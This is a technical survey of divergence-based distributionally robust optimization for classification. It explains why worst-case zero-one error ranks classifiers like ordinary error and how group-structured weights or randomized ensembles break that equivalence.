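# Over-pessimism and outlier sensitivity of divergence-based robust training for classification

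## Robust training as reweighting of the training data

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "landbird" or "waterbird" for a photograph, or "toxic" or "harmless" for an online comment. Engineers usually build one by fitting a model to labeled examples, assuming that future inputs will look like past ones. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) drops that assumption and selects the model with the lowest loss (a measure of how bad its predictions are) under the worst distribution in a chosen set around the training data. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand.

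One popular form of robust training requires the model to do well under every reweighting of the training examples within a set divergence from the original weights. This approach has two problems in classification. When the loss is the error rate, the worst-case error ranks classifiers the same way the ordinary error rate does. With the smooth losses used in training, the worst-case weights concentrate on the examples with the highest loss, which are often mislabeled.

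### A case where ordinary training fails

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $N$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$. Every example has the same weight, so a group with 1% of the examples has 1% of the total weight, and a model can perform poorly on that group with little increase in the average loss.

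Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds that mostly match, with waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) counts only 56 training images, or 1.2%, that show a waterbird on land. A model can therefore do well on average by using the background and ignoring the bird. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), ordinary training reached 90.7% average accuracy but only 64.9% worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a logistic classifier on top of a frozen image network correctly classified 97.3% of landbirds on land but only 56.5% of waterbirds on land.

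Average accuracy hides nearly all of this. A common convention, which *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) follows, weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, so a classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose 1.2 points. The problem also occurs outside these composite bird images. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, classifiers trained in the ordinary way tend to use gender as a stand-in for hair color and then fail on blond men, as *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) describes.

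### One loss for testing, another for training

People want a classifier to make few mistakes. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. But it is nearly useless for training. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu et al., 2018) gives the usual reason: the zero-one loss is neither convex nor continuous. A small change to a model's parameters typically leaves the number of mistakes the same, so there is no slope to follow.

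Training therefore minimizes a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the zero-one loss. The most common is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With two classes, a model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 makes a mistake and incurs a cross-entropy of 0.92. With a probability of 0.01 it makes the same mistake, but its cross-entropy is 4.61, about five times as high. The zero-one loss, which is used in testing, is 1 in both cases. This mismatch matters a great deal when the training method gives more weight to examples with high loss.

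### The adversary and its weights

DRO needs a way to decide which distributions count as close to the training data. An f-divergence is one. Take a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, compute the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities at each point, and average $f$ of that ratio:

$$D_f(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right]$$

If $Q$ equals $P$, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. The set for robust training contains every $Q$ that puts no probability where $P$ has none and satisfies $D_f(Q\|P)\le\rho$. The radius $\rho$ determines how large a shift the model must withstand.

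When $P$ is the training set, $Q$ cannot contain any new example. All it can do is give the existing ones more or less weight. Write $r_i$ for the ratio at example $i$, and the robust objective becomes a game between the learner and an adversary, which is a name for the inner maximization:

$$\min_\theta \max_{r} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\ell_i(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad r_i\ge 0,\;\; \frac1N\sum_i r_i = 1,\;\; \frac1N\sum_i f(r_i)\le\rho$$

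The weights average 1, so the adversary can raise some only by lowering others. The value it reaches is the worst-case risk. (Other notions of distance behave differently. Wasserstein distances, which measure the cost of moving probability from one place to another, do allow new points, as Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out.)

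The constraints treat all examples alike, so the weight the adversary gives an example depends only on its loss. The adversary does not use information about whether the label is correct or which group the example belongs to.

The choice of $f$ determines how steeply an example's weight rises with its loss. With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the divergence and a multiplier $\eta$ on the constraint that the weights average 1, the first-order condition for any example with positive weight is $f'(r_i) = (\ell_i-\eta)/\lambda$. Most of the literature uses one of three choices of $f$.

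- For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $f(t)=t\log t-t+1$ and $f'(t)=\log t$. The weight is proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$, so it grows exponentially with the loss.
- For the chi-square divergence, $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ and $f'(t)=t-1$. The weight is $1+(\ell_i-\eta)/\lambda$ where that is positive and zero otherwise. In other words it is linear above a threshold, and examples below the threshold drop out.
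- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) comes from an $f$ that is zero up to $1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond it. The only limit is then a ceiling of $1/\alpha$ on each weight. The adversary puts that weight on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples and zero on the rest, so the worst-case risk is the average loss over that worst fraction.

A toy dataset of ten examples shows the difference. Eight have a loss of 0.1, one has a loss of 1, and one has a loss of 3.

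| Objective | Weight at loss 0.1 | Weight at loss 1 | Weight at loss 3 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Kullback-Leibler, $\lambda=1$ (radius 0.87) | 0.35 | 0.86 | 6.35 | 2.02 |
| Chi-square, $\rho=3$ | 0 | 1.84 | 8.16 | 2.63 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.2$ | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |

Had the chi-square radius been 4.5 or more, the single worst example would have taken all the weight.

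Training on such an objective requires little change to ordinary training. Each step draws a small batch, computes the losses, solves for the adversary's weights within the batch, and takes an ordinary gradient step on the reweighted losses. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, showed that the error from working batch by batch shrinks as batches grow. In their experiments on digits and on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, the error was small for nearly every batch size above 10.

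### A guarantee without group labels

If the designers of a system know which group each example belongs to, they can train directly on the worst group, but often they do not know. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) proposed chi-square DRO for this situation. The method was attractive because its guarantee requires only a lower bound on the share of the smallest group.

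The argument is easiest to follow with CVaR. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest group's share of the data, and consider any group with share $\alpha_k\ge\alpha$. The adversary can put weight $1/\alpha_k$ on each member of this group and zero on everyone else, because these weights average 1 and none exceeds $1/\alpha$. The CVaR is the largest weighted average loss the adversary can achieve, so it is at least as large as this group's average loss. This holds for every group, so reducing the CVaR lowers an upper bound on the worst-off group's loss, without group labels.

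A chi-square ball of suitable radius contains all of CVaR's options, which extends the chain by one link. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, state it as

$$\text{worst group's loss} \;\le\; \text{CVaR}_\alpha \;\le\; \text{chi-square risk with } \rho=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1\alpha-1\right)^2$$

(The second inequality needs $\alpha\le\tfrac12$, which always holds for the smallest of several groups that do not overlap.)

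That radius is larger than needed. Weights that average 1 and stay below $1/\alpha$ have a chi-square divergence of at most $\tfrac12(1/\alpha-1)$, without the square. For a group with a 10% share, a radius of 4.5 is enough, but the formula gives 40.5. At 40.5 the adversary can put all the weight on the worst 1.2% of examples, whereas CVaR would make it spread the weight over 10%. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, bound the chi-square risk by the mean loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations of the loss, which is three standard deviations at a radius of 4.5 and nine at 40.5.

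Definitions of the chi-square divergence differ by a factor of 2 across papers. Duchi and Namkoong, Levy and colleagues, and Zhai and colleagues include a factor of $\tfrac12$, while Hashimoto and colleagues and Kuhn and colleagues omit it, so a radius of $\rho$ in the first convention is $2\rho$ in the second. Hashimoto and colleagues use the radius $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, which is correct for their definition. But when they rewrite the inner maximization as a minimization over a threshold, they use the leading constant from the other convention, $\sqrt{2(1/\alpha-1)^2+1}$, instead of $\sqrt{(1/\alpha-1)^2+1}$. For a 10% group, these constants are 12.8 and 9.1. The resulting bound is looser but still valid, and their training procedure is unaffected because it tunes the threshold directly.

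Their paper was motivated by a feedback loop in which members of a poorly served minority leave, the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the service gets worse again. To test DRO as a remedy, they trained autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American and Standard American English and had 1,000 crowdworkers type with them. They used the workers' answers to simulate how the user base would evolve. With DRO, the minority group's median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while the majority did slightly worse. They also recognized that DRO is vulnerable to outliers (training examples from outside the distribution one wants to learn), because a cluster of corrupted examples with high loss can look just like a neglected minority. They left open whether any method could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers.

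The guarantee brings some practical benefit on Waterbirds. In the 2025 comparison above, CVaR training raised worst-group accuracy from 64.9% to 73.1% (±7.1 points) and left average accuracy at 90.7%. Methods that use group labels do far better. Group DRO, which trains on whichever labeled group currently has the highest loss, reached 90.6% on the worst group in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), though the size of the gap is only approximate because the numbers come from separate papers. In 2020, Levy and colleagues found that DRO cut the worst subgroup's loss by 17.5% to 27% on their digit task but improved its accuracy only slightly. They concluded that the benefit appears mainly in continuous measures such as the log loss and much less in the zero-one loss.

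### Two meanings of "too pessimistic"

Critics often call divergence-based DRO over-pessimistic because it guards against so many shifts that the protection stops being useful. They use the term for two quite different outcomes.

In one form of over-pessimism, robust training returns the ordinary classifier. Hu and colleagues use "too pessimistic" in this sense. They proved that, for classification, the robust objective can yield the classifier that is optimal for the unshifted training distribution. This classifier is no worse than the one ordinary training would have produced, but it is no more robust either.

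Robust training can also lower accuracy. Zhai and colleagues found this in 2021 on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They trained the same small neural network with ERM, CVaR and chi-square DRO. Both robust versions had lower test accuracy than ERM, on average and also on the worst of four demographic groups, even though the guarantee is supposed to protect worst-group accuracy. Their accuracy also fluctuated from one stage of training to the next, even while the robust loss fell steadily.

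## Why the zero-one loss leads back to the ordinary classifier

Robust training can end up at the ordinary classifier because every example has a zero-one loss of 0 or 1, so the error rate describes the whole collection of losses. The adversary chooses its weights from the losses alone, so the worst case depends only on the error rate. With cross-entropy, two classifiers with the same average loss can have very different worst cases, because one may have a moderate loss on every example and the other a huge loss on a few.

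### The theorem

Let $R(\theta)$ be the error rate of the classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ its worst-case error rate over all distributions within an f-divergence of $\delta>0$ from the training distribution. Hu and colleagues proved the following for any two classifiers $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ (their Theorem 1).

If $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)<1$, then

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)<R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)\iff R(\theta_1)<R(\theta_2).$$

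If $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)=1$, then

$$R(\theta_1)\le R(\theta_2)\implies R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)=1.$$

So when the worst-case error rate is below 1, it ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate. A worst-case error rate of 1 means the adversary can move all the weight onto the classifier's mistakes. The same is then true for every classifier with at least as many mistakes, so they all tie. Both statements also hold on a finite sample, where the ordinary error rate is the fraction of examples the classifier gets wrong.

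Suppose an engineer could minimize the worst-case error directly. If the lowest attainable worst-case error is below 1, the classifiers that attain it are exactly those with the lowest ordinary error. If it is 1, every classifier in the model family attains it, however high its ordinary error, so the robust objective is less useful than ordinary training for choosing a classifier.

### The proof

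Let $e$ be the classifier's error rate. Correct predictions have zero loss, so the weighted error rate is the share $q$ of the total weight that falls on misclassified examples. The adversary makes $q$ as large as the radius allows.

Under the zero-one loss, the adversary gains nothing by treating one mistake differently from another. Suppose a classifier gets two of ten examples wrong, and the adversary gives the mistakes weights of 4 and 2 and each correct example a weight of 0.5. The weights average 1, and the mistakes make up 60% of the total. With $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, the divergence is $(9+1+8\times0.25)/10=1.2$. If both mistakes get a weight of 3 instead, they still make up 60% of the total, but the divergence falls to $(4+4+2)/10=1.0$.

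This works for every convex $f$, because a convex function of an average is never more than the average of the function (Jensen's inequality). Averaging the weights over the mistakes, and separately over the correct cases, leaves $q$ alone and cannot raise the divergence. The adversary can therefore restrict itself to two numbers, a weight of $q/e$ for each mistake and a weight of $(1-q)/(1-e)$ for each correct case. The worst-case error is then the largest $q\le1$ with

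$$e\,f\!\left(\frac{q}{e}\right)+(1-e)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-e}\right)\le\delta.$$

The worst-case error depends only on $e$, $f$ and $\delta$, so two classifiers with the same error rate have the same worst-case error, even if they misclassify entirely different examples.

We still need to show that the worst case rises with $e$. Suppose error rate $e$ has worst case $q<1$, and let $e'>e$.

- If $e'\ge q$, the adversary can still add some weight to the mistakes (unless $e'$ is already 1), so the new worst case is above $q$.
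- If $e'$ lies between $e$ and $q$, look at the left side of the inequality as a function of the error rate, with $q$ held fixed. It is convex, it is at most $\delta$ at $e$, and it is zero at $q$, where no reweighting is necessary. Strictly between the two it must be below $\delta$. The adversary can reach $q$ with some of its radius left over, and it can use the remainder to go further.

For the ten examples with $\delta=1$, two mistakes give a worst-case loss of 0.6, as above. With three mistakes, the adversary reaches 0.6 at a divergence of only 0.43, and 0.76 at the full radius.

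The proof of the theorem's other statement fixes $q$ at 1. The divergence the adversary needs to put all the weight on the mistakes shrinks as the error rate rises, so a radius that is enough at one error rate is enough at every higher one.

### Closed forms

From here on the chi-square divergence uses $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, without the factor of $\tfrac12$, so a radius $\delta$ here equals $2\rho$ in the previous section.

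For chi-square, the left side of the inequality simplifies:

$$\frac{(q-e)^2}{e}+\frac{(q-e)^2}{1-e}=\frac{(q-e)^2}{e(1-e)}.$$

Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $q$ gives the worst-case error

$$q=e+\sqrt{\delta\,e(1-e)},$$

which reaches 1 at $e=1/(1+\delta)$ and stays there. The square root of $e(1-e)$ is the standard deviation of the zero-one loss, so this is the mean loss plus $\sqrt\delta$ standard deviations. The previous section gave that expression as an upper bound for losses in general. For the zero-one loss it is exact until it reaches 1.

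The Kullback-Leibler divergence leaves an equation to solve numerically for the $q$ above $e$:

$$q\log\frac{q}{e}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-e}=\delta.$$

Its worst case reaches 1 at an error rate of $\exp(-\delta)$.

CVaR has the simplest form:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\left(1,\frac{e}{\alpha}\right).$$

CVaR needs its own argument, because the proof by Hu and colleagues relies on the adversary using its whole radius, and CVaR has no radius, only a cap on each weight. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives a short direct proof. No weight may exceed $1/\alpha$, so at error rate $e$ the misclassified examples can hold at most a share $\min(e/\alpha, 1)$ of the total weight. The adversary can attain this share, which is therefore the CVaR of the zero-one loss. It never falls as $e$ rises, so a classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR. If the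 lowest error rate in the model family is below $\alpha$, the converse also holds, and the two objectives have the same minimizers.

(Their written proof has a small slip. It gives the CVaR as $e/\alpha$ for every classifier in the family, which is true only of those with an error rate of at most $\alpha$. The conclusion survives, because the others have a CVaR of 1, which is above the minimum.)

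The CVaR formula also gives a second route to the general result. Duchi and Namkoong express the worst-case risk over an f-divergence ball as the largest of a family of mixtures of CVaRs at different levels $\alpha$. With the zero-one loss, every CVaR in these mixtures is $\min(1,e/\alpha)$, which never falls as $e$ rises, so the worst-case risk never falls either. This is slightly weaker than the theorem because it does not rule out the worst-case risk staying constant over some range of $e$ while below 1, but it shows that changing the divergence will not help.

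The equivalence assumes that the classifier gives each input one fixed prediction and that the adversary can weight each example separately. It fails for randomized classifiers and for group-level weights, as the next section explains.

### Two classifiers

Suppose one group makes up 10% of a population. Classifier A is wrong about everyone in that group and right about everyone else, so its error rate is 10%. Classifier B is wrong about 12% of the people in every group. The worst-group error is 100% for A and 12% for B. Anyone using robust training to protect small groups would want B.

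| Set of distributions | Worst-case error of A | Worst-case error of B | Error rate at which the worst case reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, $\delta=0.5$ | 0.31 | 0.35 | 67% |
| Kullback-Leibler, $\delta=0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.53 | 61% |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.1$ | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Chi-square, $\delta=9$ | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Chi-square, $\delta=81$ | 1 | 1 | 1.2% |

The small sets favor A, and the large sets produce a tie. By the theorem, no f-divergence and no radius will ever favor B.

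It may seem odd that A can have a "worst-case" error of 0.31 when it fails an entire group. The explanation is that the chi-square set with $\delta=0.5$ is too small to contain that group. To concentrate on a group with share $m$, the adversary gives its members a weight of $1/m$ and everyone else zero, which costs a divergence of

$$m\left(\frac1m-1\right)^2+(1-m)=\frac{1-m}{m}.$$

*Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence balls* (2026) gives the same condition for finite distributions. At a radius of $\delta=0.5$, the condition admits only groups that make up at least two thirds of the population. Admitting a 10% group requires a radius of at least 9.

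At that radius, the set contains every collection of people that makes up at least 10% of the population. This includes many more groups than an engineer has in mind, because the set is not restricted to a list of real groups. One of them is the people B misclassifies. They have nothing else in common, but they make up 12% of the population, and B's error among them is 100%.

For the same reason, the last column of the table also gives the share of the smallest group that each set covers. If the adversary can put all its weight on any group with share $m$, it can put all its weight on a classifier's mistakes once they make up a share $m$ of the data. So under a set that covers every group that makes up at least 10% of the data, all classifiers with error rates of 10% or more have the same worst-case zero-one loss of 1.

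The DRO guarantee still holds formally, since the worst-group error is at most the worst-case error for both classifiers. But a bound that equals 1 for every candidate cannot be used to choose among them. The bound is exact for A, whose worst-group error is 1, while B's worst-group error is only 0.12. Hashimoto and colleagues note that their bound is tighter when losses vary much more between groups than within them. A and B are the extreme cases, since A's errors vary only between groups and B's only within them.

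### The oversized radius

The last row of the table uses the radius from Hashimoto and colleagues, which is larger than a 10% group requires. It is larger because their proof bounds the squared deviation $(r-1)^2$ of every example's weight by the largest possible value, 81. Only the 10% of the population inside the group can deviate that much. When the group does not overlap with the rest, the other 90% have a squared deviation of 1, so the average is only 9.

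The difference matters for the zero-one loss. At $\delta=81$, any classifier with an error rate above 1.2% has a worst-case error of 1. On most realistic tasks every trained classifier exceeds that rate, so a practitioner who follows the formula and evaluates with the error rate will get a worst-case error of 1 for all of them. With the exact radius, the worst-case error falls below 1 once the error rate is below 10%.

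Even there, chi-square is more pessimistic than CVaR at the same level of protection. At an error rate of 1%, the worst case is 0.31 for chi-square with $\delta=9$ and 0.10 for CVaR with $\alpha=0.1$. At 5%, the worst cases are 0.70 and 0.50. Neither divergence changes the order of the classifiers.

### The same result in control engineering

Control engineers met this fact in a different form. They often work with chance constraints, which limit the probability of a bad event to a small value. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) states that requiring a chance constraint to hold for every distribution in an f-divergence ball is equivalent to imposing an ordinary chance constraint with an adjusted limit. The adjusted limit has a formula for chi-square, but must be found by a one-dimensional search for Kullback-Leibler.

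A misclassification is also a bad event, so the theorem applies directly, and a robust requirement on the error rate is equivalent to an ordinary requirement with a stricter limit. For example, requiring a worst-case error of at most 30% over the chi-square ball with $\delta=0.5$ is the same as requiring an ordinary error of at most 9.4%.

When the event is rare, how much stricter the requirement must be depends heavily on the divergence. In *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024) took 25 normal distributions and found the smallest ball containing all of them for each of several divergences. They then computed how unlikely a violation must be under the distribution at the center of each ball for its probability to stay at or below 1% throughout the ball.

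With a cap on the probability ratio (a CVaR-type set), the cap was 2.05 and the limit was 0.49%. With chi-square, the radius was 0.36 and the limit was 0.03%, which matches the closed form above. With Kullback-Leibler, the reported limit was zero.

The square root in the chi-square formula causes the gap between 0.49% and 0.03%. When $e$ is tiny, $\sqrt{\delta e}$ is many times larger than $e$, so the ball raises a probability of 0.03% to 1%. Under a cap of 2.05, a probability can at most roughly double.

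### A more favorable reading

Since the ordinary classifier minimizes the worst-case error, one could also conclude that ordinary classification is already robust. *Curriculum Loss* (2019) makes this argument for training data with corrupted labels. The clean distribution is unknown, but suppose that it lies within some f-divergence $\delta$ of the corrupted one. The sensible aim is then to do well under the worst candidate for the clean distribution, and by the theorem the classifier with the lowest zero-one error on the corrupted data does exactly that. (Finding this classifier is another matter, because the zero-one loss is so hard to minimize.)

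The argument is correct, but the guarantee it gives can be weak. Suppose a task has two classes and perfectly predictable labels, and someone flips 20% of the labels at random. The chi-square divergence of the clean distribution from the corrupted one is then 0.25. The true rule has an error rate of 20% on the corrupted data, and the formula gives it a worst-case error of 40%. No classifier has a better worst case, but 40% is a poor estimate of how the true rule will perform, since its error on clean data is zero.

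### Consequences for choosing a model

The equivalence has its most direct effect on model selection. Training needs a smooth loss, but validation can use the zero-one loss, so robust models can be compared by their worst-case error rates. If an engineer trains twenty models with different training radii and amounts of regularization, then keeps the one with the lowest worst-case validation error at some fixed radius, that will be the model with the lowest ordinary validation error. If the radius is large enough to protect small groups, all twenty models may instead have a worst-case error of 1.

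Hu and colleagues pointed out that this problem affects the choice of hyperparameters such as regularization strength. They left the worst-case error rate out of their own results on eight datasets because it would have added no information beyond the ordinary error rate.

In the 2025 Waterbirds comparison described earlier, ordinary training and CVaR training had the same average error rate, 9.3%, and therefore the same worst-case error under any f-divergence. With chi-square and $\delta=0.5$, the worst-case error is 0.30 for both. With an uncertainty set large enough to cover the 1.2% of images that show waterbirds on land, it is 1 for both. These scores do not reflect that CVaR training was about eight points more accurate on the worst group.

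The worst-case error is still a valid bound. If classifier A has an error rate of 10%, no shift within the chi-square ball at $\delta=0.5$ can push that above 31%, which may be useful to someone planning a deployment. But anyone can compute the 31% from the 10% alone. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) still summarizes the 2018 result as a collapse of f-divergence DRO into ERM under classification losses. That is true for the zero-one loss below saturation, but it needs qualification for the smooth losses used in training.

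## Which assumptions the equivalence needs

The theorem is a statement about error rates. To get from it to the claim that robust training cannot improve a classifier, one needs three premises:

1. The adversary can give every example its own weight.
2. The classifier gives each input one fixed prediction.
3. The error rate is what people want from the classifier.

The equivalence needs the adversary to weight examples individually and the classifier to make fixed predictions, because together these assumptions guarantee that every loss the adversary can weight is exactly 0 or 1. The adversary can then raise the risk only by shifting weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. If it must weight whole groups, or if predictions are random, the losses can be fractional, and two classifiers with the same error rate can have different worst-case risks.

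### One weight per group

Hu and colleagues traced their negative result partly to the adversary's freedom, and they proposed a version of DRO that restricts it. They assume that data come in categories, and that a shift changes how common each category is without changing the examples inside it. A clinic might see more influenza A next winter and less influenza B, for instance, while each type looks the same as before. The adversary then chooses one weight $w(z)$ for each category $z$:

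$$\max_{w\ge0}\;\sum_z p(z)\,w(z)\,R_z(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_z p(z)\,w(z)=1,\;\;\sum_z p(z)\,f(w(z))\le\delta$$

Here $p(z)$ is the category's share of the data and $R_z$ is the error rate within it. For the chi-square divergence, and a radius small enough that no weight turns negative, the worst weights are

$$w(z)=1+\sqrt\delta\;\frac{R_z-R}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\,(R_z-R)^2}.$$

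Substituting them into the objective gives a worst-case error of $R+\sqrt\delta\,\sigma$, the ordinary error rate plus a penalty for uneven performance across categories.

With individual weights, the corresponding formula was $e+\sqrt{\delta\,e(1-e)}$. The difference becomes clear if one splits the variance of the zero-one loss into a part between categories and a part within them:

$$e(1-e)=\sum_z p(z)\,(R_z-e)^2+\sum_z p(z)\,R_z(1-R_z)$$

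An adversary that weights examples individually exploits both parts, whose sum depends only on the error rate $e$. If it can only weight whole groups, it can exploit only the part between categories, which may differ for two classifiers with the same error rate.

Classifier A from the previous section fails an entire 10% group, so all its variance is between groups, and its worst case at $\delta=0.5$ stays at 0.31 when the weights apply to groups instead of individual examples. Classifier B is wrong on 12% of every group, and its worst case drops from 0.35 to 0.12. The group-structured objective therefore ranks B above A, which no objective with individual weights can do.

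The drawback is that somebody has to name the groups before training. Hu and colleagues suggest class labels, finer categories within a class, or the time and place of data collection. A group that nobody listed gets no protection, and avoiding such lists was the main attraction of DRO. Group DRO, which did well on Waterbirds, is the extreme case in which the adversary may put all the weight on one listed group.

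Equivalence also fails if the adversary can change how common each input is but not how inputs are labeled, provided the labels are noisy, because the loss attached to an input is then the share of its labels that the classifier gets wrong. (On a finite training set where no input appears twice, a weight per input is a weight per example, and the equivalence returns.)

### The 2018 experiments

Hu and colleagues compared ordinary training, DRO with individual weights ("unstructured") and DRO with group weights ("structured") on eight datasets. Six came from a public repository of classification problems, and the other two were handwritten digits and newsgroup posts. All three methods fitted linear models with cross-entropy and a penalty on large parameters. The DRO radius was 0.5, and the results are averages over 50 random train-test splits.

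In one set of tasks, the groups were the class labels. In the other, the researchers merged classes into broader ones and used the original classes, now sub-categories, as the groups. For the digits, the task was to tell odd from even, and each of the ten digits was a group.

The table gives their results for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, in percent. The structured worst-case error is the highest test error rate an adversary can produce by reweighting the groups within the radius.

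| Task | Error: ERM | Error: unstructured | Error: structured | Structured worst case: ERM | Structured worst case: unstructured | Structured worst case: structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups are classes** | | | | | | |
| blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| fourclass | 24.0 | 25.7 | 27.2 | 36.9 | 38.0 | 29.5 |
| phishing | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
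| 20news | 28.9 | 30.6 | 34.7 | 44.1 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
| satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| mnist | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |
| **Groups are sub-categories** | | | | | | |
| 20news | 19.0 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 31.1 |
| satimage | 36.4 | 44.2 | 40.7 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 50.5 |
| letter | 17.5 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |
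| mnist | 13.3 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |

On "adult", a set of census records used to predict high incomes, ordinary and unstructured robust training produced classifiers with nearly the same ordinary error and structured worst-case error. Structured training raised the ordinary error by 3.4 points to 18.7%, but cut the structured worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1%. These two errors are close because the classifier makes mistakes at nearly the same rate in both classes.

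Unstructured DRO had a higher average error than ordinary training on all twelve tasks. It improved the structured worst case on only two, "blood" and the class version of "letter". On the class version of "satimage", it raised the error from 25.2% to 30.8% and the structured worst case from 39.5% to 47.9%. Hu and colleagues suspected that outliers were the cause.

Structured training had the lowest structured worst case on eleven of the twelve tasks, as expected, since the test used the same groups, divergence and radius as the training. The exception was again the class version of "satimage", where its error was seven points higher and its worst case was no better. On the sub-category version of "letter", it lowered the worst case from 52.1% to 43.0% but raised the error from 17.5% to 34.2%, which few users would consider a good trade.

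The choice of divergence also mattered. With chi-square at the same radius, unstructured DRO stayed within one percentage point of ordinary training on nine of the twelve tasks, so it mostly returned something close to the ordinary classifier. Kullback-Leibler, whose weights grow exponentially with the loss, lost accuracy. Both kinds of over-pessimism therefore appear in these experiments.

Group weights also come with a slower proven convergence rate. For linear models, Hu and colleagues proved a bound on the distance between the estimated and ideal parameters that shrinks like $N^{-1/4}$ rather than the usual $N^{-1/2}$, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data. Their proof covers nearly any f-divergence, and they note that a proof for one specific divergence might recover the usual rate.

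### Randomized predictions

The equivalence can also fail without groups. The boosting paper by Zhai and colleagues, which gave the short CVaR proof, keeps the weights on individual examples but randomizes the classifier's predictions.

Their example has five classifiers, each 90% accurate, and at least four of them classify every example correctly. Each classifier has a 10% CVaR of 1, because its mistakes make up the worst tenth of the data. A system that draws one of the five at random for each prediction is still 90% accurate on average, but its 10% CVaR is 0.2, because half of the examples have an expected loss of 0.2 and the other half have a loss of 0. The chi-square worst case at $\delta=0.5$ also falls, from 0.31 to 0.17.

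Randomizing a classifier can never raise its CVaR at a given error rate. The upper bound of $\min(1,e/\alpha)$ from the previous section still applies when $e$ is the expected error. A deterministic classifier always reaches this bound, while a randomized one does so only if its mistakes are concentrated enough.

In this example, though, a majority vote of the five classifiers would always be right, so its CVaR would be 0. Randomization does better than voting only for people whom most of the models misclassify. If seven of ten models misclassify someone, a majority vote is always wrong for that person, but a randomly drawn model is right 30% of the time.

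To find a good set of models, Zhai and colleagues adapted boosting, a classical technique that trains a series of models, each of which concentrates on the mistakes of the earlier ones. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a model with equal weights on all examples.
2. Give each example a weight proportional to $e^{\eta m}$, where $m$ is the number of models so far that misclassified it and $\eta$ is a step size.
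3. Train the next model on the reweighted data, and repeat until there are 50 or 100 models.
4. Use validation data to choose the probability of drawing each model, by solving a linear program that minimizes the CVaR at the desired $\alpha$.

Only the last step depends on $\alpha$, so an engineer can change the level of protection without training the models again.

If the training procedure can reach a weighted error of at most $g$ whatever the weights are, then with enough models the ensemble's CVaR on the training data is guaranteed to come as close to $g$ as one likes. The researchers estimate that coming within 0.1 of $g$ on 50,000 examples would take at least 500 models. In practice, the gains were slow after about 30 models, and the method took three to six times as much compute as ordinary training.

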